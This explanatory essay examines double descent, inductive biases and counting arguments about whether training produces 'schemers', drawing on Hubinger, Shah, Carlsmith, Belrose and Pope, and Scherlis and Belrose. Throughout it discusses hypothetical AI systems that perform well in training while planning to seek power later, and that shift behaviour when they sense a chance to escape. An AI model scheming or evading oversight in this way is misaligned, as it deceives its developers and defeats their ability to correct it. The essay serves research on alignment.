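AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Going right and going to the coin scored equally well in training, so which one the system learned depended on the biases of the training algorithm.

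Alignment researchers worry about the same ambiguity in far more capable systems, which could do serious harm in situations that never came up in training if they learned the wrong rule. This is why some of them became interested in double descent and the comparison with random sampling.

### Hubinger's two posts

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote two blog posts about double descent in December 2019. The first, "Understanding 'Deep Double Descent'", explains the curve by the number of models that fit the training data. Very few fit at the interpolation threshold and many more fit beyond it, so SGD's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to find some of these models rather than others, have more effect beyond the threshold. Hubinger concluded that these biases are essential to modern machine learning and that nobody knew exactly what they were.

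Hubinger connected this to *mesa-optimisers*, trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal objective. A search procedure can replace a long list of separate responses, so he expected a learner that favours simple models to favour mesa-optimisers. The same preference for simplicity could favour an internal objective that is simpler than the intended one and agrees with it only in training.

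In the second post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), he argued against the view that these biases will stop mattering as AI systems grow. That view comes from Bayesian statistics, where enough data outweighs the prior. Hubinger replied that every model beyond the threshold fits the training data, so any further improvement has to come from the biases. If they favour simplicity, a larger model with zero training error must be simpler than a smaller one, despite having more parameters. He doubted that this is true when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the network, because the weights contain a lot of noise, but he suspected that it is true for some measure of "essential complexity".

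The linear results support part of this. In the weak-features example, the norm of the minimum-norm fit becomes much smaller beyond the threshold, so the larger model is simpler in that sense. But it isn't simpler to describe, because it spreads its coefficients over all 1,000 features even when only one matters. Hastie and colleagues' results also showed that a smaller norm doesn't guarantee a lower error.

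A commenter on the second post raised a similar problem. Some people use "simple" to mean smooth, and others use it to mean short to describe. A tall square wave is short to describe but not smooth. The argument about mesa-optimisers depends on a bias towards short descriptions. Gradient descent's bias towards low rank in matrix factorisation is closer to this than its bias towards a small norm in linear regression.

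### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the first post in the *Alignment Newsletter*, found the explanation puzzling because whatever makes SGD prefer better models operates throughout training and at every model size, so it should also help at the threshold. He suggested, as a possible answer, that each training example fixes one direction in parameter space, and SGD's preference can affect only the directions that no example fixes. He added that this would not explain the peak over training time.

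Linear regression supports his suggestion. Gradient descent from zero has the same bias at every model size, but at the threshold only one set of weights fits the training data, so the bias can't affect the result. His objection does hold for explicit penalties on large weights, since a well-tuned penalty removes the peak, but most of the image runs by Nakkiran and colleagues used no such penalty.

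Shah also thought that Belkin and colleagues had exaggerated the peak by reusing weights from smaller networks. He estimated from their graphs that this raised the squared test loss at the threshold from about 0.35 to about 0.55. But the later experiments on deep networks convinced him that double descent was real.

His most important objection was that he expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data exactly, as was already true of the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. What happens beyond the threshold would then matter much less. He also thought the case for mesa-optimisers shouldn't depend on double descent, since humans are "underparameterised" in this sense and still pursue goals of their own.

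Large language models trained with roughly one pass through their text still fit his description. But the learning rule can determine much of what a model learns even when the model underfits its data. If two features are equal in every training example, linear regression determines only the sum of their coefficients, whether there are ten examples or ten million. The coin and the right-hand end of the level were two such features. Data that separates the features helps, and a little may be enough. When the coin's position varied in a couple of percent of training episodes, the problem disappeared.

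### Could a Bayesian learner show double descent?

Hubinger suspected that the curve doesn't require SGD. He imagined a learner that considers a growing class of hypotheses and always picks the one with the highest posterior probability. At first, the learner finds hypotheses that fit the data better as the class grows, until it starts to fit noise. Once it can fit all the data, further growth lets it find hypotheses with a higher prior probability. He called these stages "likelihood descent" and "prior descent".

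A commenter replied that a second descent in this example would occur because the smaller classes lacked the best hypothesis, and that Bayesian methods tend to do badly in that situation. Hubinger agreed that he had this in mind. The commenter also questioned the two stages, because a Bayesian learner takes the prior into account from the start and so might never fit the data perfectly. Hubinger accepted this for Bayesian learners but thought that current machine learning might give the prior too little weight compared with the fit.

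Much of this can be settled in the linear model, where the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability is the ridge fit if the prior and the noise are Gaussian. In the weak-features example, the smaller models lack most of the relevant features, as in the commenter's account. Yet the test error of the ridge fit has no peak if the penalty is right. The peak returns if the learner assumes there is almost no noise.

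A learner that is missing hypotheses therefore shows double descent only if it also treats what it cannot explain as signal. Hubinger's scenario is possible, but only if the learner's assumed noise level is badly wrong. His remark about giving the prior too little weight comes closest to the cause, since fitting every label exactly amounts to assuming no noise.

### Counting schemers

A counting argument is an inference that a trained model will probably have bad goals because most of the models that fit the training data would. The best-known version concerns scheming, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines as performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. If good performance is a useful route to power, a system with almost any ambitious long-term goal has a reason to perform well. A system that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal to perform equally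 well. In the strict form of the argument, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that perform well, so we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith sets out this version but relies more on a looser one. He argues that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless something about training rules it out. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". He estimates a probability of about 25% that standard methods, applied to a goal-directed system somewhat above human level, would produce a schemer. He also warns that counts can mislead when training selects against schemers. For example, a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans, which could lower its score.

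In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) applied the same reasoning to overfitting. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than generalise, so by the strict argument trained networks should nearly always fail to generalise. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. Networks trained on such problems do generalise, even though the share of these functions that gets at least half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute.

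Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so a limit on what they can represent can't explain why they usually generalise well. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a two-class test, while networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%.

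Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't justify such a low estimate, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. They also give some direct reasons to doubt scheming, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

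### What should be counted

Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody should count the ways of implementing functions, not the functions themselves. If the data points lie on a line, many other functions also pass through them. But a short program can draw the line, and short programs have far more versions than long ones, as with Buzaglo and colleagues' 100-bit strings.

Another commenter put rough numbers on this. If a network has a megabyte of memory and a table of memorised answers fills half of it, the other four million bits can take any values, so 2^4,000,000 settings of the memory produce the same table. A general rule that needs only a thousand bytes leaves almost eight million bits free, so far more settings produce it. This kind of count implies that networks will generalise, as random interpolators do on small tasks.

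Hubinger is therefore right that the parody doesn't refute every counting argument. But his reply also makes the original argument much harder to complete, because nobody has measured how much of parameter space schemers occupy. He acknowledged that researchers don't understand the parameter space of neural networks well enough to count over it effectively. One of the essay's authors answered that a calculation using the actual distribution of initial weights would be legitimate but would no longer be a counting argument, so the two sides disagree here mostly about what to call such a calculation.

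Such a count could easily favour either schemers or non-schemers. Suppose there are a million schemer-like goals for every acceptable one, and each takes equally many bits to specify. A million is about 2²⁰, so if the reasoning that scheming requires fixes 20 more bits of the weights, the schemers' advantage disappears. A defender of the counting argument objected in later comments that a system capable of dangerous deception must already contain the machinery for this reasoning, so scheming requires no extra bits. Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of the additional reasoning to outweigh any advantage from simpler goals. Both kinds of system need detailed concepts of things like honesty and human values, so a schemer's goal can be simpler only in how it refers to a concept.

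*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how to pick the chord at random. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

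A commenter proposed drawing all the weights of an enormous transformer at random, and expected a vanishingly small share of any superintelligent systems this produced to be friendly. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the possible genomes for a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counts provide weak evidence, which becomes weaker the less the sampling resembles real training. This seems more reasonable than either the strict counting argument or the claim that counts provide no evidence.

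### Which premises need training to resemble random sampling

Carlsmith also discusses an argument based on distance. Once a system understands that it is in training, SGD may be able to raise its score by changing its goal. Because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them is probably close to the goal it has. He compares this to a house with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. The inference fails if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, and schemer-like goals could be grouped like that, since they all extend beyond the current task. SGD also moves in small steps, so it may not reach a nearby schemer if the intermediate steps don't improve the score.

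| Premise | Does it need training to resemble random sampling over parameters? |
|---|---|
| Among models that fit, larger ones are simpler | No. It needs a learning rule that favours simple fits |
| Most functions that fit are schemers, so training will probably find one | It needs a uniform choice over functions, which random parameters don't give |
| Most parameter settings that fit are schemers, so training will probably find one | Yes |
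| A schemer probably lies close to the current model | No. It depends on the path that gradient descent takes |

The last premise is the closest to what gradient descent does in linear regression, where it ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point. But the nearest fit depends on the scale of the features, so the number of candidates doesn't determine it either.

The third premise requires only a rough resemblance between training and random sampling. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. They find a weaker claim more plausible: that training reaches different low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume, even if it doesn't sample evenly within each region.

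Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around a trained network by moving away from its weights in random directions and measuring how far they could go before its outputs changed noticeably. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated the chance that randomly sampled weights would land in this neighbourhood at about one in 10^360,000,000. By the end of training, an image network poisoned to generalise badly had a smaller neighbourhood than a normally trained one, as the weaker claim predicts. The difference was visible even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. They hope that such measurements could eventually help to detect scheming.

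The estimated volumes may be far from the true ones. Each estimate also covers only one neighbourhood, whereas a counting argument needs the total volume of all neighbourhoods of each kind.

In the image experiments, training resembled random sampling closely for wide networks on clean digits, less closely with noisy labels, and poorly with 16 images and well-scaled starting weights. The third premise therefore can't be taken for granted even for image classifiers. If it fails, that alone wouldn't favour either side, because SGD's additional biases could make schemers more or less likely.

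These experiments provide little evidence about scheming itself. Mingard and colleagues compared networks only by their labels for test images from the same source as the training images. Networks that agreed on those images would count as identical even if they behaved differently on other inputs, which is how a schemer differs from an honest system. They also estimated each function's frequency from 10,000 to a million trained networks, so an outcome much rarer than one in a million would usually not appear.

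Developers train large language models in stages. Before they train a model to be helpful or to pursue long tasks, they pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, so its weights no longer resemble a draw from the initial distribution. The relevant random sampler for the later stage would start from the pretrained weights and accept random changes that fit the new training data. None of the image experiments sampled this way.
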